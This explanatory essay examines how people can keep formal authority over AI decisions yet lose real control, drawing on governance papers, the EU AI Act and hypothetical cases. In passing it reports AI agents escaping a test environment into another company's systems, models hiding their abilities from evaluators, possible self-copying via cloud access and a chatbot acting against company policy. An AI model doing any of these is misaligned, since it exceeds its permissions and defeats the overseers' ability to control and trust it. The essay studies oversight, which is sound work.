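# When human control over AI decisions stops being meaningful: strategies people cannot evaluate and decisions faster than institutions

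## Formal authority and real control over AI decisions

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) has a legal side and a practical side. Lawmakers and managers usually give legal control to a particular person or group, such as an official who signs off on decisions, an operator with a stop button, or a board that can withdraw a product. Those people may not be able to use that power effectively, and ensuring that they can is harder now that AI systems draft plans, compare options and carry out decisions that people used to handle themselves. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study how people can have legal authority over AI decisions without having practical control.

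In a hypothetical case, a health minister has to reorganise her country's hospitals before winter, and her ministry asks an AI system for a plan. The system produces four hundred pages on which wards to close, where to move staff and what to buy, in what order, over five years. The minister has the legal right to reject all of it. But the officials who used to model patient flows left two years ago, nobody at the ministry can tell whether the forecasts in the annex are sound, and there is no alternative plan. The money for the old arrangement runs out on Friday, so she signs.

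Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, whether or not the holder can use it. The minister has full formal authority. Effective control is the practical ability to change what happens, for reasons of one's own, before it is too late, and she has very little of it. She could reject the plan, but if she cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, her choice would be arbitrary. She could order a proper review to give her reasons, but it would not finish until March, too late for her to act on them.

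The case is plausible because governments are short of technical expertise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its *Preliminary Report* of July that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change. The UN General Assembly set up the panel, which has 40 members (United Nations, 2026). The report added that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. These findings concern the governing of AI more than its use inside a ministry, so they do not show that ministers already approve plans they cannot evaluate.

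### Degrees of delegation

Institutions can hand over more or less, and it helps to tell four levels apart. Take the buying of drugs for one hospital. An AI system that advises recommends a supplier, and a human buyer does the rest. One that acts after approval fills in the order and waits for the buyer's click. One that acts under supervision sends the orders by itself while somebody watches a screen and can halt it. One that acts alone sends them with nobody watching, and people learn what it bought when they read the accounts. (Engineers speak of a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop for approval, supervision and full autonomy.)

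The level of delegation determines where a person has a chance to step in, but it is a poor guide to whether the person can use that chance. The minister had little real control even though the AI system only gave advice, while a thermostat acts alone all day without its owner losing any control worth having. The UN panel similarly notes that human review does not automatically improve the outcome when AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with software tools, carry out a workflow. This holds whether the reviewer comes in at the end or at every step. The panel prefers to put people where uncertainty is high, where the context or the ethics matter, or where no automatic check exists yet.

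The size of what people delegate also matters. An order for antibiotics is a single action, and a buyer can check it against a price list and the stock room in ten minutes. The five-year plan is a strategy, a connected series of choices aimed at a goal, and can be judged only by how those choices work together over time. Closing a maternity ward looks terrible on its own but may be sensible if a better one opens twenty kilometres away and ambulances can get there. A person can therefore have good reasons for approving each step of a strategy without having judged the strategy as a whole.

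*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction using terms from management theory. Operational decisions are procedural, and people can usually tell when one was wrong. Strategic decisions are long-term, somewhat ill-defined and hard to prove wrong at the outset. The category also depends on whose perspective is taken, so hiring one driver is an operational decision for a delivery company but may be a strategic one for the driver. The ministry's procurement office may well have seen its own decision as operational, the purchase of a piece of software.

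### Control as a loop

Chin and colleagues criticize much of the writing on AI and loss of control for never defining control, and they offer a definition. Being in control means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come true anyway, and then reliably achieve them. Under this definition, someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and someone who wins the lottery once does not control the lottery, because they cannot win it reliably.

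The paper also expresses the idea as a function. Let g be a goal and s a system, meaning whatever someone uses to reach the goal, such as staff, money, incentives or software. Then f(g, s) is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system is good enough to reach it reliably, and "no" otherwise. A person or institution controls g when it has some s available for which f(g, s) = "yes". Control therefore always belongs to a particular party and concerns a particular goal. The minister may firmly control her press office but not her hospitals. Nobody could actually compute f, because the paper leaves "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, but the function is useful for keeping people from talking about control in general.

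Reaching a goal requires a feedback loop. The system senses the state of the world, decides what to do by comparing that state with the goal, intervenes, and then senses again to see what the intervention did. A thermostat runs this loop, and so does a health ministry when officials compare waiting-list figures with a target, move money, and check the new figures. Whoever decides needs a good model of what they are steering, a result that Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. This is a problem for the minister because the only model of her hospitals is now in software that her staff cannot check.

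The paper derives four ways to lose control from this picture. People may become unable to set goals, or to reset them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament, for example, cannot set any. A traveller who refuses to leave his planned route when the road closes misses his flight and his holiday, failing at a large goal because he kept to a small one. If the hospital plan ties the ministry into five years of contracts, the minister's successor will be stuck with the plan even if willing to change it.

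The loop can fail at any step. Sensing failed in 2018 when an Uber test vehicle in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software never classified her correctly. Deciding failed before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers correctly identified the risk that its O-ring seals would fail in the cold, but managers under schedule pressure launched anyway. A correct decision can also come too late, as when a patient waits so long for surgery that it no longer helps.

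A controller may also have too few possible responses. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a system needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with ordinary cold can fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year fails in any weather, however powerful the boiler. Chin and colleagues argue that the range that matters is the one a system will actually use, which can be much narrower than its range on paper. In their example of human oversight, a person in charge of an assembly process that is too complex for them may freeze and so stop overseeing it. This can happen even when nothing else goes wrong, because the process was too complex for them from the start.

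Goals can also diverge when parts of an organisation, human or machine, pursue aims that undercut those of the whole. One of the paper's examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which was not hostile but offered discounts against company policy.

The paper concedes that these four overlap. A failure to reset a goal can also count as a bad decision or as divergence from some higher goal. The argument is conceptual and uses illustrations rather than experiments, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often control fails.

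If the hospital plan works and waiting lists shrink year after year, the minister may seem to be in control, having set a goal and achieved it. Chin and colleagues would not rule this out, since they require people to have control only over the things they care about, not direct control over an AI system. They cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", by which giving up control at a lower level can be necessary to keep it at a higher one. A delivery company does not steer its drivers' vans, yet the parcels arrive. Whether the minister has control depends on the word "reliably" in the definition. The minister needs a way to tell whether the plan is working that does not depend on its author, and a way to change course if it is not. The delivery company has both, because customers complain when parcels go missing and the company can change the route or the driver.

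### Technical and institutional control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control over a system from institutional control. Technical control exists if people can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control exists if identifiable people have the knowledge, authority, independence and time to use those means. Institutional control depends on technical control, because people with authority still need a working way to stop the system. But technical control doesn't guarantee institutional control. An off switch can work perfectly in an organisation where nobody is allowed to press it, or where nobody would dare.

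The minister has formal authority and complete technical control over the document, which she can put in a drawer. Nobody has bribed or threatened her. Her case is unusually pure because she lacks real control only for want of information and time.

Rosenbacke and colleagues find the same gap at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic's published rules for its models forbid them to resist being shut down. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this rule is right for the models but leaves open who has the power to shut them down and who decides when to use it. At present, the companies build the systems and make the decisions about them, outside evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept that a system can be stopped only after someone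 has stopped it, or has tested the ability to do so while independent observers watched.

Its own definition of control also requires accountability for those who fail to act. That requirement may be too strict, because accountability only gives people a motive to use power they already have. A night-shift operator who can cut the power to a misbehaving system has effective control of it, even if nobody records her name or asks her about it afterwards.

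### Meaningful human control and its loss

Meaningful human control, as the literature uses the term, combines formal authority with effective control. On the argument discussed here, it lasts only while those in charge can assess the evidence, challenge the options and enforce an alternative. The phrase comes from arms control. In 2013 Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought it into the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Campaigners worried that a demand for "human control" alone would be too easy to meet, since even a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in a sense in control. Diplomats adopted the phrase when states began talks on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, without first agreeing what it meant, and the vagueness probably helped it spread. Philosophers and engineers have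 since applied it to self-driving cars and medicine, and Rosenbacke and colleagues now apply it to AI laboratories, investment funds and hospitals. The UN's scientific panel may not discuss autonomous weapons, because its mandate excludes military AI.

Official accounts of losing control are mostly about the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term, in Chin and colleagues' paraphrase, for AI systems operating outside human control. According to the report, the danger depends partly on where people deploy a system: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what channels the system has to affect the world, and what its permissions allow. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to copy itself, whereas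 a customer-service chatbot cannot. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. A few months later, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and reached another company's live systems.

The UN panel's July report describes a risk of losing control of one or more AI agents but does not formally define loss of control. According to the panel, the risk grows as people grant agents more agency, and current oversight cannot manage it because evaluators cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The panel also observes that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with stated expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability.

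The minister has lost no control by either account, because her AI system hid nothing and did what her ministry asked. Chin and colleagues would still count her as a possible case of lost control, because they think people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They point to courts struggling with large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence, and to workers whose skills fade after long reliance on AI assistance. They also summarise an argument by Jan Kulveit and others that ordinary incentives could gradually move economies, cultures and states away from human preferences until people can no longer influence outcomes. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time".

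Each delegation to an AI system can be reasonable. Suppose a ministry lets a system check its forecasts, and the forecasts improve. The ministry then lets the system produce them, and the two officials who did that work move to other posts. When the next plan is due, the quickest way to get a draft is to ask the system. Nobody has handed over any legal power, and the minister still signs everything that requires a signature.

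Chin and colleagues argue that steering a political system by incentives and constraints is still steering, however imperfect. They are answering the view that outsiders can only disturb such a system and never command it. Some theorists who hold this kind of view would say that the minister never had control to lose. Chin and colleagues' answer seems right for a ministry. Before the officials left, a minister who disliked a forecast could send for the people who made it and ask what would happen if the winter were mild. To regain that ability, she would have to hire and train a new team, which takes years, and the hospitals would need plans in the meantime.

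## The argument that authority requires evidence, challenge and enforcement

The hospital minister signed a plan that her staff could not check, with no alternative on her desk and the old money about to run out. So much was missing at once that her case cannot show which gap cost her control. The general argument has five steps, four premises and a conclusion:

1. Authority over a decision is meaningful only if its holder could change the outcome for good reasons.
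2. That takes three abilities: to assess the evidence, to challenge the options and to enforce an alternative.
3. Losing any one of these abilities is therefore enough to lose control.
4. AI can take them away, by producing strategies that an institution cannot evaluate or by acting faster than the institution can respond.
5. So people can keep their formal authority over AI decisions and still lose control of them.

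Premise 1 proposes a meaning for "meaningful", and people accept or reject it based on its consequences. Premise 2 makes each ability necessary and premise 3 only spells that out, so a single case of someone who lacks one ability and still has control would refute both. Neither implies that the three abilities are sufficient, since an official may have all of them and still take a bribe. Premise 4 is the only one about AI, and it is a factual claim about what AI can do. The conclusion is therefore only that control can disappear while authority remains, and the argument gives no estimate of how often that happens.

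### Changing an outcome for good reasons

*Human-controllable AI* (2025), a paper on designing systems around meaningful human control, comes close to premise 1. Its test is whether human choices truly shape the final outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI tool's diagnosis, for example, the tool must let her change it, and her version must take effect. But a doctor who changes every tenth diagnosis on a whim also passes this test, because her choices shape the outcome. She would fail premise 1 because of its condition "for good reasons".

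How often people follow a system is weak evidence of whether they have this kind of control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). External auditors found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that rates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but it also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement.

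A hypothetical example shows why the rate at which people follow a system's recommendations cannot establish whether they act for good reasons. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A careful officer overturns exactly those 50. A careless officer overturns 50 at random, of which on average only 2.5 are wrong. Both officers follow the system 95% of the time. Let h be the share of wrong recommendations that an officer overturns, and a the share of right ones. For the careful officer, h − a = 1 − 0 = 1. For the careless one, h − a = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. An officer who rejects everything also scores 0, because h and a are both 1. The difference measures how far an officer's decisions depend on whether the system is right, which is roughly what acting for good reasons means here.

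The three abilities in premise 2 also need exact definitions. People can assess the evidence if they can access the evidence behind a recommendation and tell, in the time they have, whether it supports the recommendation. They can challenge the options if they can safely put an objection or another option to someone who has to answer before the decision takes effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole factory and nobody may punish them for it. People can enforce an alternative if one exists and they can make it happen before the consequences become irreversible.

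No single person needs all three abilities. Leaders have always relied on experts, and a minister may leave the checking to her staff as long as one of them can do it.

### Three cases with one ability missing

In a hypothetical case, an AI system works out each night how much water to release from a dam above a town. The river authority has the legal right to release a different amount.

In one version of the case, the supplier treats the rainfall readings and the forecasting model as trade secrets, so the duty engineer sees only the recommended figure. She can reach her director at any hour, get other figures from the system on request, and set the gates as she chooses. She can therefore change the outcome, but she is no more likely to do so on a night when the figure is dangerously wrong than on any other night.

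In another version, the engineer can see the readings and notices that the model doesn't account for melting snow. Her director, two hundred kilometres away, can set the gates by phone, but the rules allow her to send him only a confirmation that she has received the night's figure. The water is released as the system recommended, even though one of the authority's employees knows about the error and another has the power to change the release.

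Or suppose the engineer sees the mistake, and the director agrees and orders a smaller release, but the release doesn't change. The gates now take commands only from the supplier's software, and the last refit removed the hand winches.

In each version the river authority keeps its legal rights and two of the three abilities but loses control of the dam. This supports premises 2 and 3, although the version without challenge is the weakest case. A person who could both read the instruments and move the gates would not need answers from anyone else, so she would seem to have control without challenge. Her options might still be limited. A release that is safe for the town may waste water that farmers need in July, and she may never learn of a better schedule unless she can ask for alternatives or question what the system maximises. But she could still prevent a flood, which is a good deal of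 control. Premise 2 should therefore be read as saying that challenge is strictly necessary only where the people who see the evidence are not the people who decide, as in most large organisations.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, defines "authoritative corrigibility" as an institution's capacity to connect a well-founded challenge to a decision that can change practice. The institution needs a way to record evidence, access to somebody responsible, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the power to carry out that reply. An advisory panel falls short if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. An institution can meet the standard and still keep the disputed system, provided it documents its reasons and can revise the decision later.

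Real cases are less clear-cut than the dam, as several in the EDPS paper show. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Enforcement was the main thing missing, but not the only one. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement.

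Oncologists using IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, mainly lacked evidence. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence. Job-centre advisers in Poland lacked adequate evidence, opportunity to challenge and enforcement. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. The advisers had the authority to overrule it, but they had too many cases and too little training, the results were hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

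Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is harder to classify. Its software compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the understanding and the theoretical power to overrule the software, but managers rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. If the staff really had all three abilities, people had control and used it badly, which is consistent with the argument. But if clerks who stopped to check would have been in trouble for missing their targets, they had no safe way to challenge the software, much like the engineer with one permitted message.

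### Other lists of what control takes

Several authors have drawn up their own lists. Rosenbacke and colleagues start from a person who has to control a frontier AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask what a reviewer needs for approval to be more than a formality. Arthur Sidney, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), proposes a six-part "Institutional Authority Test".

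| List | Evidence | Challenge | Enforcement | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Detecting a serious problem | Challenging the decision | Stopping the system and reversing it | Something to lose by failing to act |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Usable evidence | Not listed | Authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome | Time to assess the evidence |
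| Sidney, in Legal Theory Blog | Relevant information | Not listed | Authority over the function in question and authority to intervene | Accountability, governance while the system runs, coordination, public legitimacy |

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with detection, a step that "assessing the evidence" can obscure, since people cannot assess evidence of a problem they have not noticed. They also distinguish stopping a system from reversing its decisions. If a bank switches off a faulty lending system, the applicants it has already rejected still do not have mortgages. But reversal cannot be necessary for control in every case, because some decisions cannot be undone. For those, they require that people be able to prevent or constrain the decision before its effects become irreversible.

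The requirement of having something to lose relates to the distinction between answerability and accountability in theories of public accountability. Answerability means having to explain a decision, while accountability also means that the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "the name is decoration" if a record of who decided can change nothing.

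Sienicki and Sienicki separate authority from means, much like the distinction between institutional and technical control. They leave out challenge, perhaps because they have a single reviewer in mind, but they do list time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, gives an extreme example of too little time. In documented cases from active conflicts, officers took as little as twenty seconds to approve the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems, and they used that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. They did not examine or understand how the system had classified the target.

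Time matters through its effect on evidence, challenge and enforcement, so it need not be counted as a fourth condition. Twenty seconds is too short to assess the evidence or get an answer to an objection, but somebody who could do both in that time would not need more. Rosenbacke and colleagues also treat time as a constraint on everything else in their account.

Sidney is more concerned than the others with whether control lasts. For him, the responsible person or body must remain able to intervene as systems, suppliers and dependencies change. He uses "authority drift" to describe the gradual transfer of practical power to AI systems or outside companies without any explicit decision to give up control. He also allows several bodies to share authority, so long as there is a traceable path from evidence to a decision to enforceable action, which is close to the three abilities in sequence.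 Public legitimacy is a separate question, because a gang that seized the dam, with its instruments and engineers, would control the water without having the right to.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took another approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), proposing two conditions that don't mention intervention. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. "Tracing" requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does.

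This is a real challenge to premise 3. Suppose the dam's software reliably lowers the water when the town is in danger and otherwise saves it for the farmers. The system then satisfies tracking even with the winches gone, so their absence doesn't prove that anybody has lost control. But if the town spreads onto the flood plain and the software keeps protecting the old boundary, the authority needs evidence to notice the problem and some way to change what the software does. Tracking can hold for years without the three abilities, but the authority could neither tell when it had stopped holding nor restore it. Premise 3 is therefore still true for decisions that matter over a long period.

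### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has a rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

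- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence speaks against it
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

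Article 14 mostly covers evidence and enforcement. It barely provides for challenge, because it assumes that the person who understands the output can also override it. If an organisation gives those jobs to different people, the article doesn't provide anyone for the person who understands the output to object to, or any right to an answer.

A special rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, comes closest to a challenge. It bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would catch half of the false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.5² = 75%. They catch fewer if both tend to trust the machine in the same cases. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

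Article 14 mostly governs how companies build and deliver a system. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is a partial step towards institutional control.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of the leasing industry.

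The EDPS paper, which does not claim to interpret the law, takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and others (2024): a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", meaning that overseers try to reduce the risks to the people affected. Agency partly overlaps with challenge because it includes freedom from fear of the consequences of an override. Fitting intentions and having something to lose both affect whether people use their control well.

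The EDPS also uses a different standard from premise 1, because it counts oversight as meaningful only when it improves the quality of decisions. An engineer who lowers the release on good evidence and turns out to be mistaken has exercised control under premise 1 without improving the decision. The EDPS definition suits a regulator who wants to know whether oversight is worthwhile, but it makes control partly a matter of luck. The same paper makes the more practical proposal that organisations treat a system as if it were acting alone wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations.

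### The moral crumple zone

People can also be held responsible for outcomes they do not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. Elish argued that in an automated system, the person nearest the controls can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

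One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand. The EDPS quotes her conclusion that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, and adds that the pilots relied on automation they did not understand well enough. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Susienka quotes a similar warning that Karen Yeung wrote for the Council of Europe in 2019. Yeung expected the people supervising AI systems to be reluctant to intervene, and warned that they might become "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

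Not everyone who takes the blame is a crumple zone. The safety driver in Uber's fatal Arizona crash was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's design had done too little to keep her attentive. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against the company. Some of the blame was fair, because she had some control and could have looked at the road. But Uber had given her the dull job of watching a machine that usually drove without her help, a job people are known to do badly.

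Any scheme that holds people accountable for decisions before they are able to control them risks creating a crumple zone. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on every consequential decision, and a company could satisfy that by finding a junior employee to sign. They try to prevent this by requiring that the person be senior and that reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that judging by outcomes encourages surgeons to keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

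These safeguards help, but they cannot replace the abilities. A senior official who has twenty seconds and no data is still a crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision they had little control over. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* against carelessly adding a person to the process. They set out the roles that regulators might want a person to play, so that regulators can choose among them deliberately.

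### Whether control can be lost by degrees

All three abilities come in degrees, so a critic may object that nobody loses control at a particular moment. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, and they stress that the number has no calibrated scale or universal threshold.

Suppose that the dam's system recommends a dangerous release. Let e be the chance that somebody at the river authority recognises the danger. Let c be the chance that this person then persuades someone with the power to act, and f the chance that the order takes effect in time. The chance of stopping the release is the product of the three:

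h = e × c × f

If any factor is zero, h is zero, which is premise 3. Under the formula, the authority can also lose much of its control while every factor stays above zero, a case premise 3 does not cover. With all three factors at 0.95, h is about 0.86, and the authority stops roughly six in seven dangerous releases. If each factor drops to 0.7, h falls to about 0.34, and it stops about one in three. Nobody at the authority would say that any one ability had gone, and Sidney's authority drift might look like this to the people there.

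The critic is therefore right that premise 3 needs rewording. People lose control when their combined abilities fall below what the decision requires, which depends on the stakes. Catching one in three may be good enough for bad stationery orders but not for floods. Some cases will be borderline, but the engineer who sees only a single figure clearly lacks control.

The numbers here are invented. Real ones would be hard to get, because dangerous recommendations may be rare and few organisations record warnings that led to no action. Experiments on whether people overrule bad AI advice come closest to measuring e. For c, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they think is a better indicator of control than how often someone stopped a system.

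### Whether control matters if the outcomes are good

Someone could accept all five steps and still not be troubled. If the hospital plan shortens waiting lists and the dam never floods the town, it may not seem to matter who was in control.

This objection is right for many decisions. A spam filter makes thousands of choices a day, its users notice mistakes quickly and largely agree on what counts as one, and a lost message is usually recoverable. Users can judge the filter by its record and don't need control over each choice. The objection weakens as outcomes become slower to appear, harder to undo or more open to dispute.

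People disagree about which outcomes are good more often than it seems. Susienka points out that a bank's credit system may be designed to avoid risky loans rather than to assess each applicant accurately, and so may reject some people who would have repaid. The bank's owner and an applicant who needs the loan would judge that outcome differently. She also discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black ones. The owner of COMPAS rejects much of the criticism, and the disagreement is largely about what fairness means. The claim that only outcomes matter does not settle who decides which outcomes are good, or who can change that decision later.

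Susienka goes further and argues that something is lost even when the AI is right and human experts would have decided the same. In her view, a person facing life in prison or the refusal of a life-saving treatment is owed what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which is due to anybody simply as a human moral agent. Somebody has to "bear the moral weight" by endorsing the judgment for this particular person while understanding what it will do to their life. A judge who reads out an AI system's sentence has not done that. Susienka thinks the judge loses something too, because people who hand over such decisions stop exercising their own moral capacities. She concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

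Susienka overstates part of her argument. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but doctors also decide how to treat a patient based on what happened to earlier ones. And a defendant might well prefer a correct verdict from a machine to a wrong one from a judge who felt the gravity of the decision. Susienka can reply that she is describing a loss, which can be real even when it is worth accepting. That is fair, but it means her argument alone cannot show that people should keep control when doing so reduces accuracy.

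She also limits her argument to roles that carry duties of care or responsibility, such as those that doctors have to patients, judges to defendants and citizens to one another. The dam's engineer is not judging anyone, but people still have more ordinary reasons to keep control of a reservoir schedule. The system may be wrong, and they may come to want something different from it.

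## When people cannot judge an AI's strategy

Premise 4 is that AI can take control away from people by giving them strategies they cannot evaluate. The health minister struggled to evaluate hers partly because of the plan itself and partly because her ministry lacked forecasters and time. A ministry with a good modelling team and six months might have judged the same plan well.

Evaluability is the degree to which a given decision-maker, with the time and help available, can tell a good strategy from a bad one. The score h − a, which separated the careful officer from the careless one, can serve as a measure of it. Suppose that a decision-maker d receives a pile of strategies, some good and some bad, along with a time limit t and a certain amount of help k, and that she uses the best method open to her. If h is the share of the bad strategies that she rejects and a the share of the good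 ones, then

E(d, t, k) = h − a

Unlike the two officers' score, which described what they did, E describes what a decision-maker could do. An official who signs everything without reading it may therefore still have a high E.

Nobody could measure E directly for hospital plans without a set of plans whose results were already known. The formula is still a useful reminder that the claim "people cannot understand the AI's plan" is incomplete unless it specifies which people, by when and with whose help.

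A strategy that is hard to find may be easy to judge. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while with a pencil, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes a minute. An AI system can therefore be far better than people at finding answers that people can still judge.

People can judge a strategy by checking its reasoning, predicting its effects independently, comparing it with alternatives or relying on the adviser's record. How well each works depends heavily on the problem.

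### A proof, a Go move and an industrial policy

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small core program checks each step of a proof, and if it accepts them all, the conclusion follows from the premises. Readers therefore don't have to trust the model or follow the argument, but they do have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement doesn't establish that theorem.

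Other manuscripts in the release have no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors, according to the Next Web. Specialists have to check them by reading them. A referee who spent two weeks on each of 722 manuscripts would need almost 28 years.

Independent prediction helps a little with mathematical proofs. If a theorem makes a claim about every whole number, a computer can test the first billion. One failure refutes the claim, but a long run of successes does not prove it. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured a pattern in prime factors that holds for every number from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one. Comparing a proof with alternatives does not show whether it is valid.

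Go is a harder case. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a kind of move professionals had learned to avoid. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, the chance of a person choosing that move was about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

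AlphaGo gave no reasons in words. It had compared far more continuations than a person could follow, estimating its chance of winning from each. The professionals predicted the move's effects independently, but their first predictions were poor. With a veto, they might well have blocked a good move. An independent prediction helps only when the predictor is good enough, and the person in charge may be unable to judge this.

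Comparison works unusually well in Go because anyone can have strong programs play out the same position hundreds of times, from move 37 and from alternative moves, and count the wins. The result in Seoul is weak evidence about the move, since AlphaGo might also have won with a conventional one. A track record also builds up fast, because a game lasts hours and nobody disputes who won.

Suppose an economy ministry asks an AI system for a ten-year plan to build a battery industry, with subsidies, power lines, training colleges and tariffs in a set order. Officials can read the reasoning and catch arithmetic errors. But the conclusions rest on forecasts, such as the price of lithium in 2033, and sound reasoning from a false forecast still produces a bad policy. The ministry's economists can predict some effects, perhaps the cost of the first factory, but the effects over ten years depend on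 what other countries do and who wins the next two elections.

The officials could ask for three other plans, but if the same system writes all four, they are choosing among options it selected. The country can try only one of them. Economists may later estimate what would have happened otherwise by comparing the country with similar ones, but by then the ministry will have spent the money. So the ministry has to rely heavily on the adviser's record.

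### What a track record can show

People who cannot judge a piece of advice can sometimes judge the adviser. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's version of this idea. For Raz, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to evaluate its record independently.

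The arithmetic of records is discouraging. Let p be the chance that any one of an adviser's strategies fails badly, and suppose that the outcomes are independent. The chance of n strategies in a row without a bad failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the run must be so long that an adviser with p = 1% would manage it at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

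The adviser therefore needs 299 strategies without a bad failure, which takes about 25 years at one a month. If one of them does fail badly, the number rises to 473, or more than 39 years. Shorter runs rule out only much higher failure rates:

| Strategies without a bad failure | Time at one a month | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 months | 39% |
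| 12 | 1 year | 22% |
| 60 | 5 years | 4.9% |
| 120 | 10 years | 2.5% |
| 299 | about 25 years | 1.0% |

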